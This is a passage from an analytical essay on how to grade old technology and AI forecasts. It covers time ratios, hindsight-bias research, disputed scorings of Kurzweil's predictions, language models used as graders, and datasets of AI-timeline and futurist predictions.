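A ratio of 1 means the event happened exactly when the author predicted, and a ratio of 2 means it took twice as long. In 1950, Turing allowed about 50 years for his prediction. Researchers first reported results that met his description 75 years later, in 2025, so his ratio is 75 ÷ 50 = 1.5.

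If the event has not happened, the ratio of elapsed time to predicted time is a minimum. In 1962, Good predicted an explosion in science after 16 years. A grader who thinks it had still not happened by the end of 2026 would record a ratio of at least 64 ÷ 16 = 4. Leaving out such cases would make forecasters' timing look better than it was, since the longest delays are often the ones that have not ended.

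In 1959, Good forecast 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which means he expected the true figure to be between 0.67 and 1.5 times his estimate. A rule that accepts predictions up to 50% late has the same upper limit.

The ratio can mislead when the predicted time is short. If an event predicted in two years takes four, the ratio is 2, which looks worse than Turing's 1.5, although the event was only two years late and his was 25. The grader should therefore also give the error in years. What counts as a good ratio depends on the prediction's wording. Any ratio up to 1 is a success for "within thirty years", but a ratio below 1 is a failure for "not for thirty years", where a high ratio counts in the author's favour. An undated prediction has no ratio unless the grader supplies a deadline, and the ratio then partly measures the grader's guess.

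## Hindsight bias and the choice of graders

Even when a prediction has a clear event, a deadline and a probability, someone still has to judge it, and that person usually knows the outcome. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This bias is hard to avoid with early predictions about thinking machines. For example, most people qualified to grade Simon's chess forecast already know that it failed.

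### The founding experiments

Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students at two Israeli universities short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know about. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible outcomes. One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating that a particular outcome had happened, a different one for each group, so three of the four groups read something false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage. In one version of the experiment, they gave these average probabilities:

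| Outcome | Students who did not know the outcome | Students who read that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

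Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Someone grading an old essay may likewise give most weight to the sentences that match what later happened.

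It can be reasonable to raise a probability after learning an outcome. If we draw two red balls and two blue balls from an urn, and the fifth ball is blue, we have some reason to think the urn contains more blue balls than red. The mistake is to believe we would have said so before the fifth draw. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third, students guessed the answers of others who did not know the outcome, and overestimated by 8.7 points. A grader does something close to this third task when judging how surprising a prediction was in 1957.

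People also misremember their own forecasts. For *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Beyth asked students, before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, to estimate the chances of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. After the trips, the students wrote down their original estimates from memory and said which events they thought had happened. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The opposite shift, toward remembering lower probabilities for events they believed had not happened, was too weak to rule out chance.

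Hindsight bias makes even honest authors unreliable when they recall decades later what they expected. Minsky's account of what he told Kubrick computers would be like in 2001 is weaker evidence of his expectations than anything he wrote at the time.

### How large the bias is and what reduces it

Two meta-analyses found a fairly small effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found an overall correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two results are close. If people's judgments follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.39 means that a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than about 65%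 of people who don't know it would.

Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, from 2021, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The successful replication involved 890 people and found a difference of 0.60. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that the 2021 researchers also replicated a 1977 study of hindsight bias in judgments about the future, with 608 people and a difference of 0.40.

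The bias can even reverse. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them, although their memories of their expectations shifted towards what happened. The bias is probably real, given how many studies have found it, but a grader can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points from every judgment.

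Telling people to ignore the outcome does little to reduce hindsight bias. Fischhoff's instruction to do so reduced the average effect only from 10.8 to 9.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Training people to think about their own judgment may not help either. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people recalled how confident they had been before a task, and their memories shifted towards how well they had actually done. The bias was the same in people who had received the training and people who had not.

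Practice at ignoring a known outcome is more promising. Participants in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* judged events both with hindsight and as if they did not know the result, in different orders. Two weeks later, they tried again to judge the events as if they did not know the results. Those who had finished the main study with a hindsight judgment gave the true outcome an average probability of 63%, compared with 54% for those who had finished by trying to ignore the result. This suggests that a grader who has checked whether a prediction came true should finish by estimating how likely it would have seemed when the author made it.

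Keeping the outcome from the people who interpret the prediction is safer still. Lehner and colleagues did part of this by using separate groups to read documents and to check events. But readers who know nothing about AI's history may misunderstand the text.

### Two ways hindsight changes a score

Hindsight can change what a prediction seems to mean. In *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, Armstrong gives the example "Two mighty towers will fall." After September 11, 2001, this seems to describe the attack on the World Trade Center. Before then, it could equally have meant that two institutions would lose their power, or that somebody would film Tolkien's *The Two Towers*. Armstrong told his graders to ask whether people at the time could have foreseen the outcome from the prediction. If they could not, its author should get no credit.

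Luu reports that people credit the designer Buckminster Fuller with predicting Bitcoin because he spoke of a future accounting system that would measure wealth by energy, and computers use energy to create Bitcoin. In the original interview, Fuller argued that wealth could only increase because energy cannot be destroyed, and that the new system would make the whole world successful. Bitcoin does not fit that description. Someone writing resolution criteria for Fuller's system without having heard of Bitcoin would probably not have described anything like it.

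Hindsight also affects judgments of difficulty. Arb Research asked its graders to rate each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend to support it. It multiplied this rating by a correctness score of 0 for wrong, 1 for ambiguous or nearly right, and 2 for right. A correct prediction with a difficulty of 4 therefore earns 8 points, but if hindsight makes it seem so obvious that a grader rates its difficulty 2, it earns only 4.

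Failed predictions always score zero on this scale, however reasonable they were. Hindsight can still damage the author's reputation, because a failed forecast may look foolish to people who know why it failed. If the bias makes a success seem more surprising than it was, rather than less, its author will get too much credit. A grader should therefore look for evidence of how difficult a prediction seemed at the time, and not assume that every rating is too low.

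### Ray Kurzweil's disputed record

Several people have graded the dated predictions of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, and their results range from 3% to 86% correct. The higher figure comes from the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. He wrote that 115 of 147 predictions had come true and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, which makes 127 of 147, or 86%.

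Diamandis cited a list of predictions on Wikipedia. Luu found the version of the list that was online when Diamandis's article appeared and graded it line by line. Of the 59 predictions Luu could grade, 4 (7%) were correct. Including a few arguable cases raised the count to 7 of 62 (11%).

Armstrong's results fall between these extremes. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided the predictions about 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements. Nine volunteers graded them as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Of their 531 grades, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. Another group, from the volunteering website Youtopia, graded almost the same statements, and the corresponding figures were 30% and 57%. In 2020, Armstrong organised a new panel of 34 volunteers, who graded 105 statements from the same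 book about 2019.

| Graders | Predictions | What counts as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamandis | 147 | Right, or off by a year or two | 86% |
| Diamandis | 147 | Right | 78% |
| 2013 panel | 172, about 2009 | Grades of true or weakly true | 42% |
| 2013 Youtopia group | 171, about 2009 | Grades of true or weakly true | 30% |
| 2020 panel | 105, about 2019 | Grades of true or weakly true | 24% |
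| 2020 panel | 105, about 2019 | Grades of true | 12% |
| Luu | 59, mostly about 2019 | Right as written | 7% |
| 2020 panel | 105, about 2019 | Average grade closest to true | 3% |

Some of the disagreement comes from partial credit. Counting near misses raised Diamandis's reported figure by 8 points, and counting "weakly true" predictions doubled the 2020 panel's figure.

The choice of predictions probably matters more. Armstrong's two panels used the same scale, but Kurzweil scored 18 points lower for 2019 than for 2009. Although the panels had different members, the longer-range forecasts seem to have been much less accurate. Well over half the items on the Wikipedia list were about 2019, so Luu graded a harder set than the 2013 panel did.

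Graders also divided the text differently. The 2020 panel gave its second-highest accuracy rating to the statement that people would try to protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, but that privacy would remain a major issue. The Wikipedia list combined a similar claim with the prediction that cameras would monitor public places and workplaces everywhere and that all actions would be recorded permanently, and Luu marked the whole item wrong. Splitting a prediction can also favour its author. Kurzweil wrote that "intelligent roads" would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The 2013 panel graded this as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, but suspected that the second was trivial.

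Paraphrasing made some predictions harder to satisfy. In the book, Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 "a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue". The 2020 panel disagreed about this statement more than about any other. The Wikipedia list has "All students have access to computers", which seems to summarize the same passage. Luu marked this summary wrong, though true in some places. That is a fair literal reading, but Kurzweil's own sentence is easier to defend.

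Graders can interpret the same words more or less strictly. Kurzweil predicted that people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because only the last was true. Kurzweil graded himself much more generously. When he defended his prediction that people would typically have a dozen computers on and around their bodies, he counted each processor core as a separate computer. A reader of Armstrong's results objected that nobody had used the word that way in 1990 either.

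The graders used different lists of predictions, so it is impossible to say exactly how much of the gap each choice explains. Partial credit explains 8 of the 79 points between Diamandis's figure and Luu's, and the later target date could explain about 18 more. The rest must come mostly from how the graders divided, worded and judged the predictions. Hindsight bias cannot be the main reason, because all the graders knew what had happened.

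### How reliable the volunteer panels were

Luu criticises how people have used the panels. The 12% from 2020 is the share of all grades that were "true", not of predictions. When Luu averaged the grades for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 averages (3%) rounded to "true".

Luu is right about the difference, but averages are misleading too. Suppose 70% of graders mark a prediction true (1) and 30% mark it false (5). The average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2, which rounds to "weakly true" even though most graders considered the prediction fully true. Averaging also reduces the number of clear failures. In 2020, half the grades were "false", but only 32 of the 105 predictions (30%) had an average that rounded to "false". The 3% and the 30% are both low partly because the graders disagreed.

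Luu also objects that volunteers skipped predictions, so those who graded more had more influence on the total. In 2013 one person graded all 172 statements and, by Luu's count, only one other graded at least half. Armstrong also calculated the results with each grader weighted equally and found very little difference. The problem was smaller in 2020, when 24 of the 34 volunteers graded every statement. Excluding the four who skipped around did not change the results to two significant figures.

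Agreement in 2020 was moderate. The standard deviation of a statement's grades averaged 0.97. It would be 0 if everyone agreed, about 1.4 if the grades were spread evenly across the five options, and 2 if half the graders chose "true" and half "false". The volunteers agreed unanimously on five statements, all about virtual reality or similar technology, and marked all five false. They disagreed most about vague words such as "rarely" and "everywhere".

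Armstrong concluded in 2013 that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster who assessed himself very badly. He argued that even 30% accuracy was well above chance. His criticism of Kurzweil's self-assessment is easier to defend than his judgment of the forecasts, because nobody knows what accuracy to expect by chance. When readers asked Armstrong how he had calculated that figure, he replied that the predictions were too varied and ambiguous to establish a base rate.

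The volunteers were told not to penalise trivial predictions, so "Computers will get faster" would count as a full success. Luu found that most of Kurzweil's successes were trivial, such as the prediction that the world economy would not collapse. Luu argues that someone who gets seven of 40 safe predictions right should not get extra credit for also making 22 bold predictions that all fail.

### Safeguards

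Hiding the author's name should stop graders from favouring people they admire, although graders may still know the outcome. Neither panel hid Kurzweil's name. Luu did not look up whether a few of his predictions had come true, explaining that Kurzweil's accuracy was so low that the answers didn't matter. Those predictions might have received more attention if they had been anonymous and mixed with other people's. Hiding the name works poorly for famous predictions such as Simon's chess forecast, which many graders will recognise, and rewording a prediction could change what it claims. A better solution is to ask graders afterwards who they think wrote each prediction and check whether their scores differ when they guessed correctly.

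Using several graders reduces individual errors but not shared ones. Suppose hindsight makes every grader overestimate how likely an event was by 10 points, and each also makes an individual error with a standard deviation of 20 points. If 25 graders work independently, averaging their estimates reduces the standard deviation of the individual error to 20 / √25 = 4 points, but the shared error is still 10 points. Armstrong recruited volunteers mainly through LessWrong, a discussion site whose readers are unusually interested in AI, so his graders may have shared other assumptions. Recruiting graders with different backgrounds would help more than adding people from the same community.

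A statistic for agreement should allow for the matches that would happen by chance. A common one is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each mark 90% of predictions wrong. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would still agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If they actually agree on 85%, then Cohen's kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The 85% agreement is mainly a result of both graders marking most predictions wrong. Even a high kappa would not mean their grades were correct, because graders with the same hindsight bias can agree perfectly.

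Difficulty ratings are more reliable when graders base them on what people wrote at the time. In 1972, for example, 27% of the respondents to Michie's poll expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% expected it to take more than 50. Neither view was unusual, so a forecaster who held the second deserves credit for being right but not for seeing something that everyone else had missed.

Without such evidence, graders argue from memory. Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* disagreed about whether it was difficult to predict in 1999 that China would be a major economic power by 2009. One called it obvious because China already had the world's seventh-largest economy and was growing quickly. Another replied that growth could have stalled, as it had in Japan, and that China's rise looked inevitable only in hindsight. The first reader suggested forecasting China's growth again using only data from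 before 1999. The other objected that many websites had since disappeared and that people who had been wrong about China would no longer cite their old articles. Writings from the time are therefore subject to survivorship bias too, and graders should collect them by a rule, as they do the predictions.

In the same discussion, one reader recalled reading Kurzweil's book in high school when it came out and marking in the margins whether each prediction seemed right. If that copy still exists, it contains one person's difficulty ratings, made before the outcomes were known. Book reviews could serve the same purpose for Simon's and Wiener's predictions.

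Arb also paid for corrections, offering $5 for each cell of its spreadsheet that it changed because of a reader's criticism. It promised to publish the criticisms it rejected as well. This is a cheap way to find factual mistakes, such as a wrong date or an overlooked invention, but it is less useful for disagreements about the rules and can't settle what counts as a prediction. Luu objected that Arb had marked a passage by Asimov about computers in professional sport "unambiguously right" although it consisted of questions, and had done the same for a statement that something "may well" happen. People can also disagree about difficulty ratings. Arb lowered one prediction's rating to 3 while Karnofsky was writing about the results, and Karnofsky thought the original, higher rating was right.

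Forecasters or their defenders should also have a chance to object to the scores. One of Armstrong's readers suggested showing graders Kurzweil's reasons for counting a prediction as correct, then measuring how much their scores changed. If a grader had not heard of a product that already existed, the reasons would correct the mistake. To limit persuasion, graders should record their first scores before reading the reasons, and the final report should include both sets of scores.

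### Language models as graders

Grading hundreds of predictions by hand is slow. Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the texts. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tested whether language models could find and score the predictions, using an article Asimov wrote for the Toronto Star. Arb's readers had found 14 technology predictions in it. OpenAI's model o1 found 15, but some of these covered the same prediction, so together they matched 10 of Arb's. The model gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb had.

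That is 70% agreement on the matched predictions, but counting those the model missed, it agreed with Arb on only half of the original 14. Spicer had also adjusted the instructions several times to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so a new text would be a fairer test. The results varied from run to run. An earlier model, GPT-4o, found 6 to 17 predictions in the same article, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable, and o1 found 12 to 17. Spicer did not ask either model to rate difficulty, expecting that to be harder.

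A second trial in 2025 used a scenario that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had written in 2021 about the years up to 2026. A human grader recorded 33 predictions. OpenAI's o3-mini produced 29. The human considered 23 of these valid, including two that the human had missed. The model sometimes merged separate predictions or invented dates for them. It also graded a prediction about 2030 as if the year had already passed.

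On the 0-to-2 scale for correctness, the model's scores differed from the human's by 0.75 on average. For 2022 and 2023, the years used to test its scoring, the human had marked 12 predictions as right, 5 as ambiguous and 2 as wrong. A grader who marked every prediction as right would have been off by an average of only (5 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 19 = 0.47. The model did worse than this baseline, partly because it could not search the web. The human grades are also imperfect, since the grader spent only about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition.

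Newer models with web access can check facts much better. In December 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used ChatGPT 5.1 with web search to grade 930 discussions from December 2015 on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The model gave people letter grades for their comments, which Karpathy combined into a ranking of the most prescient users. He reports in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (2025) that the grading took about an hour and cost $58, or roughly six cents per discussion.

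At that price, a researcher could afford to grade an author's complete works several times. But Karpathy's method has almost none of the safeguards described above. He asked the model to use "our benefit of hindsight", to research the outcomes before grading, and to pick the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments. He also asked it to name the people it graded, so their identities were not hidden. One of the discussions was about the founding of OpenAI, which made the model. Karpathy did not compare the grades with human ones, so nobody can tell from them whether the top users had real foresight.

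Telling a model to ignore the outcome is unlikely to remove hindsight bias, because much of the text it learned from was written after the events in question. That text probably includes many articles calling Simon's chess forecast a famous failure. Hiding Simon's name won't help if the model recognises the sentence. A model may also have learned from Arb's report or Luu's page, in which case its agreement with them would not be independent evidence. Running the same model ten times measures its consistency but does not provide ten independent graders.

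Developers can guard against hindsight bias in a model by choosing its training data, which they can't do with a person. If a model were trained only on text written before 1957, its training data would not reveal whether Simon's forecasts came true. The model could estimate how likely the forecasts seemed given what people had published by then, and a grader could use that estimate as a difficulty rating. An ordinary model's training data usually ends at a recent date, so it provides this safeguard only for recent predictions.

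A model trained only on text from before 1957 would probably be less capable than a modern one, because much less text would be available to train it. A modern introduction to an old book, or a scan with the wrong date, could reveal what happened later. A researcher could test for such leaks by checking whether the model assigns suspiciously high probabilities to major events after the cutoff. The model would also absorb the biases of the published record, in which bold forecasts are more common than private doubts. Because its training text should not include the outcomes, a person or a modern model would have to judge separately whether each prediction came true.

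## What datasets of past predictions show

Several researchers have collected dozens or hundreds of past predictions and graded or compared them. Their results suggest how often predictions about technology come true, which gives graders a baseline for Simon's and Wiener's records. The main collection of AI predictions is the least useful as a baseline because its dated forecasts all concern one event, the arrival of human-level AI. It is more informative about who makes such forecasts and how far ahead they look.

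### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter assembled the collection for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They searched the literature from the 1950s onwards and found 257 predictions. Armstrong and Sotala analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, after reducing each to a single year.

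There were reasons to expect poor forecasts before anyone looked at the data. Experts tend to do well at tasks that recur and that quickly show them whether they were right. Nobody gets to practise predicting the arrival of human-level AI, and a forecaster may wait decades to learn the result. Many forecasts also rested on the incomplete argument that AI would arrive once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. This follows only if AI needs nothing more than steady work on faster machines. People predict steady work fairly well. Release dates for video games, for example, are not usually far off. New ideas are much harder to predict, which is why mathematicians seldom guess when someone will solve a major problem.

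The predicted dates were scattered. Predictions labelled as expert often differed by fifty years, so many must be badly wrong no matter when human-level AI arrives.

Armstrong and Sotala used the data to test a popular explanation for bad forecasts, the Maes-Garreau law. The magazine editor Kevin Kelly proposed this law in 2007, and it holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their lives, in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait (r = −0.017). If the law were true, older people would predict much shorter waits, with a 30-year-old expecting AI in about 50 years and a 70-year-old in perhaps 15.

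The other explanation is that AI always seems to be 15 to 25 years away, which is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too far for anyone to prove the forecast wrong during the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this pattern. Of the 62 forecasts they counted as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39%).

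The pattern does not show that people chose their dates to protect themselves. Someone might believe that human-level AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year until it exists. The cumulative chance would then pass 50% after ln 0.5 / ln 0.97 ≈ 23 years. If AI has not arrived a decade later and this person still believes the 3% figure, the 50% point will again be 23 years away. AI Impacts similarly notes that some reasonable beliefs about the date would look the same after time had passed, and it considers the evidence for self-serving dates weak.

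By 2012, 15 of the forecasts had passed their predicted dates without anyone building a human-level AI, which gives a hit rate of zero. But all 15 failed because the problem was harder than the forecasters thought, so a grader should not treat them as 15 independent tests.

Armstrong and Sotala found that the waits in these failed forecasts looked much like those in the full set, even though forecasts of early dates fail first. AI Impacts argues that the newer forecasts must therefore have included fewer long waits than the older ones. It also compared forecasts from before and after 2000 directly and found similar waits. The share of forecasters who expected AI within any given number of years differed between the two groups by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But most of the forecasts were made within a twenty-year span, so opinion had little time to change.

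### The mistaken comparison of experts and non-experts

Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts gave almost identical forecasts, and concluded that nobody was really an expert on when AI would arrive. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the similarity to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

The public version of the data does not record who was an expert. One column records whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", which seems to mean either that an expert gave an opinion without reasons or that a non-expert relied on what experts thought. The column marks 62 predictions and leaves 33 unmarked, the same numbers that Armstrong and Sotala gave for experts and non-experts.

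Five people, including Good and Kurzweil, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Darrach, the journalist who wrote the disputed Life article about Shakey, was labelled an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was not. Grace found only about ten obviously doubtful labels among the 95, so the labels partly match real expertise, but not closely enough to support the conclusion drawn from the comparison.

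AI Impacts had sorted the predictors into four groups by the kind of work they did. Armstrong calculated what share of each group's forecasts put AI 10 to 25 years ahead and what share put it more than 75 years ahead:

| Group | 10 to 25 years | More than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general-purpose AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
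| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups no longer look alike, although some are tiny, with only six futurists and six "others" since 2000 in the edited data. Armstrong thought that every group except the "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away. The spreadsheet error does not affect the overall clustering, because 34 of the original 95 forecasts (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead however the forecasters are labelled.

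The correction shows that experts' forecasts differ from other people's, but not that they are better. Most of the predicted dates have yet to pass.

### Sixty-five forecasts from a few circles

AI Impacts edited the collection from 95 forecasts down to 65. It removed duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person, statements that were not about general AI, and survey results recorded as one person's forecast. It also added a few missing forecasts. The changes moved the mean date from 2040 to 2046 but left the median at 2030. The median is the better summary because a few very distant dates have a large effect on the mean.

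The edited set includes the six unusually optimistic forecasts from before 1980. The 1.6% probability of this result arising by chance may make the evidence look stronger than it is. AI Impacts chose 2000 as its main dividing line without looking at the data, but does not say how it chose 1980. The calculation also treats the six forecasts as independent, although several came from people in the same small field who read each other's papers.

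Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from three groups. The earliest AI scientists made 5 of them, before 1971. A close-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of them through mailing lists about the future of technology, made 18. Another 23 came from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser lists 29 more as "other", which would bring the total to 75. The three groups account for 46 forecasts, or 71% of 65, so the "other" count should be 19.

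The people who built the collection had close ties to two of these groups. MIRI created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of the 1990s futurists co-founded MIRI. Muehlhauser suspects that collectors from other networks, such as the machine learning community, might have found quite different forecasts.

The collection also contains only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated trends in computing power to the point where machines would match an estimate of the brain's. The collection therefore can't show how expectations changed after the early hopes failed, and it has far too few forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s to show what was typical when Simon and Wiener were writing.

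### How often technology predictions come true

Predictions about technology in general are easier to grade in bulk, because they cover many events and most of their deadlines have passed. In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) graded the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, and Muehlhauser (2016) describes the method in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. Eight judges with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities independently rated each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", and a 5 meant the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright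 counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best included pervasive use of computers in business and cheap, high-capacity communication worldwide. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

This hit rate is less reliable than it seems because a forecast passed only if its average score was 2 or lower. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2 and one gave it a 3, it averaged 2.125 and failed, even though seven of the eight thought it had come true. If four gave it a 1 and four gave it a 3, it averaged exactly 2 and passed, although only half thought it had come true. A majority vote could have produced a different hit rate.

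Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. The proposed explanation is that computers and communication equipment had been getting steadily better and cheaper, a trend already visible in 1967. The 80% figure is a misleading standard for most early predictions about thinking machines, even though they were also about computers. Whether businesses buy many computers depends on cost and speed, but for computers to think, someone must also discover how to make them do it.

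Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, which Muehlhauser takes, with some hesitation, to mean that they expected that share of the forecasts to come true. He notes that they gave odds equivalent to probabilities between 17% and 83% to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list more likely. If they gave every forecast on the main list a 90% chance, their average Brier score was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. Even at 65%, the lowest figure Muehlhauser considers plausible, they would have scored 0.29.

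Arb Research graded a larger set, the non-fiction predictions of the science fiction writers Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Most had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. The last column below adds a stricter calculation from the same counts.

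| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous ones | Hit rate if they count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, Arb's own report, summed up the three as not great but not terrible.

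Some of the successes were impressive. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. In the same year, Clarke described a world in which people could contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were. Some failures were just as specific. Asimov expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road, and in 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein predicted that we would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, but he said elsewhere that medicine would conquer it, so one of the two predictions was sure to be right.

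Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were all better at predicting what technology would be able to do than how it would affect the economy and culture. On capabilities, Asimov's hit rate was 73%, Clarke's 51% and Heinlein's 41%. On economic and cultural effects, their rates were 32%, 40% and 19%, calculated from Karnofsky's counts. This difference matters for comparing Simon and Wiener, because Simon's best-known forecasts are about what machines can do, while many of Wiener's warnings are about how machines affect people.

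Luu's results for the people on Wikipedia's list of futurists are much worse. The business speaker Patrick Dixon did best, with 10% of the predictions in a 1998 book correct. Kurzweil scored 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, though Luu read only about half of Kaku's 1997 book. Three others had made few predictions that anyone could grade yet, and Luu found none of those correct. Most predictions by John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler, who wrote two of the best-selling books about the future, were too vague to score.

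Luu blames these results largely on people who extended a trend without understanding what drove it. Dixon, for instance, saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones to spread, but did not see that they would make extra lines unnecessary.

Karnofsky mentions two further studies of technology forecasts, in which the forecasts had overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37%. He had read only the abstracts, and points out that such figures mean little unless we know how hard the predictions were.

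### Why hit rates need a measure of difficulty

The best hit rate Luu reports belongs to the economist Bryan Caplan, who says he has won all 23 of his completed bets. Caplan usually takes the cautious side against someone who has made an extreme claim. In his first bet he offered odds of 100 to 1, so he was presumably almost certain of winning. If he had a 97% chance of winning each bet, he would have about a 50% chance of winning all 23 (0.97²³ ≈ 0.50). He was also lucky in one bet, that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, because Britain left at the end of January 2020.

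Caplan is clearly good at spotting claims that are too extreme, and most of his bets were at even odds, so other people were willing to risk as much money as he did on the opposite view. But betting against extreme claims will never predict a major change until the change is already very likely. Caplan's hit rate is more than twice Asimov's, even though Asimov predicted 50 years ahead that people would read documents on a phone screen.

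Arb's difficulty rating is an attempt to correct for this. Its graders placed each prediction on a five-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Already generally known |
| 2 | Expert consensus |
| 3 | Speculative, but in line with a trend |
| 4 | Ahead of the trend, or oddly detailed |
| 5 | Prescient, with no trend to go on |

A grader can multiply this rating by Arb's separate correctness score, which runs from 0 to 2. Spicer thinks subjective measures like Arb's can be informative for predictions too vague for a Brier score.

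Suppose one forecaster makes ten predictions with a difficulty of 1 and gets them all right, while another makes ten with a difficulty of 4 and gets three right. The first scores 10 × 1 × 2 = 20 points, and the second scores 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 despite a hit rate of only 30%.

Multiplying the two numbers rewards some kinds of boldness too much, because wrong predictions lose no points. Anyone can raise their total by making more predictions, so a grader should compare average points per prediction. Even the average rewards wild guesses. A prediction with a difficulty of 5 and a 25% chance of success earns 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points on average, more than the 2 points for stating something everyone already knows.

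The ratings may not measure difficulty well either. Hit rates should fall as predictions get harder, and Heinlein's did, with only 1 right and 16 wrong among his predictions rated 4 or 5. But Asimov's rose slightly, from 44% overall to 48% for the difficult ones, and Clarke's rose from 47% to 58%. Clarke had only 24 difficult predictions with a clear result, so his increase could be chance. Or some predictions may have been rated 4 because they were detailed, even though they weren't especially unlikely.

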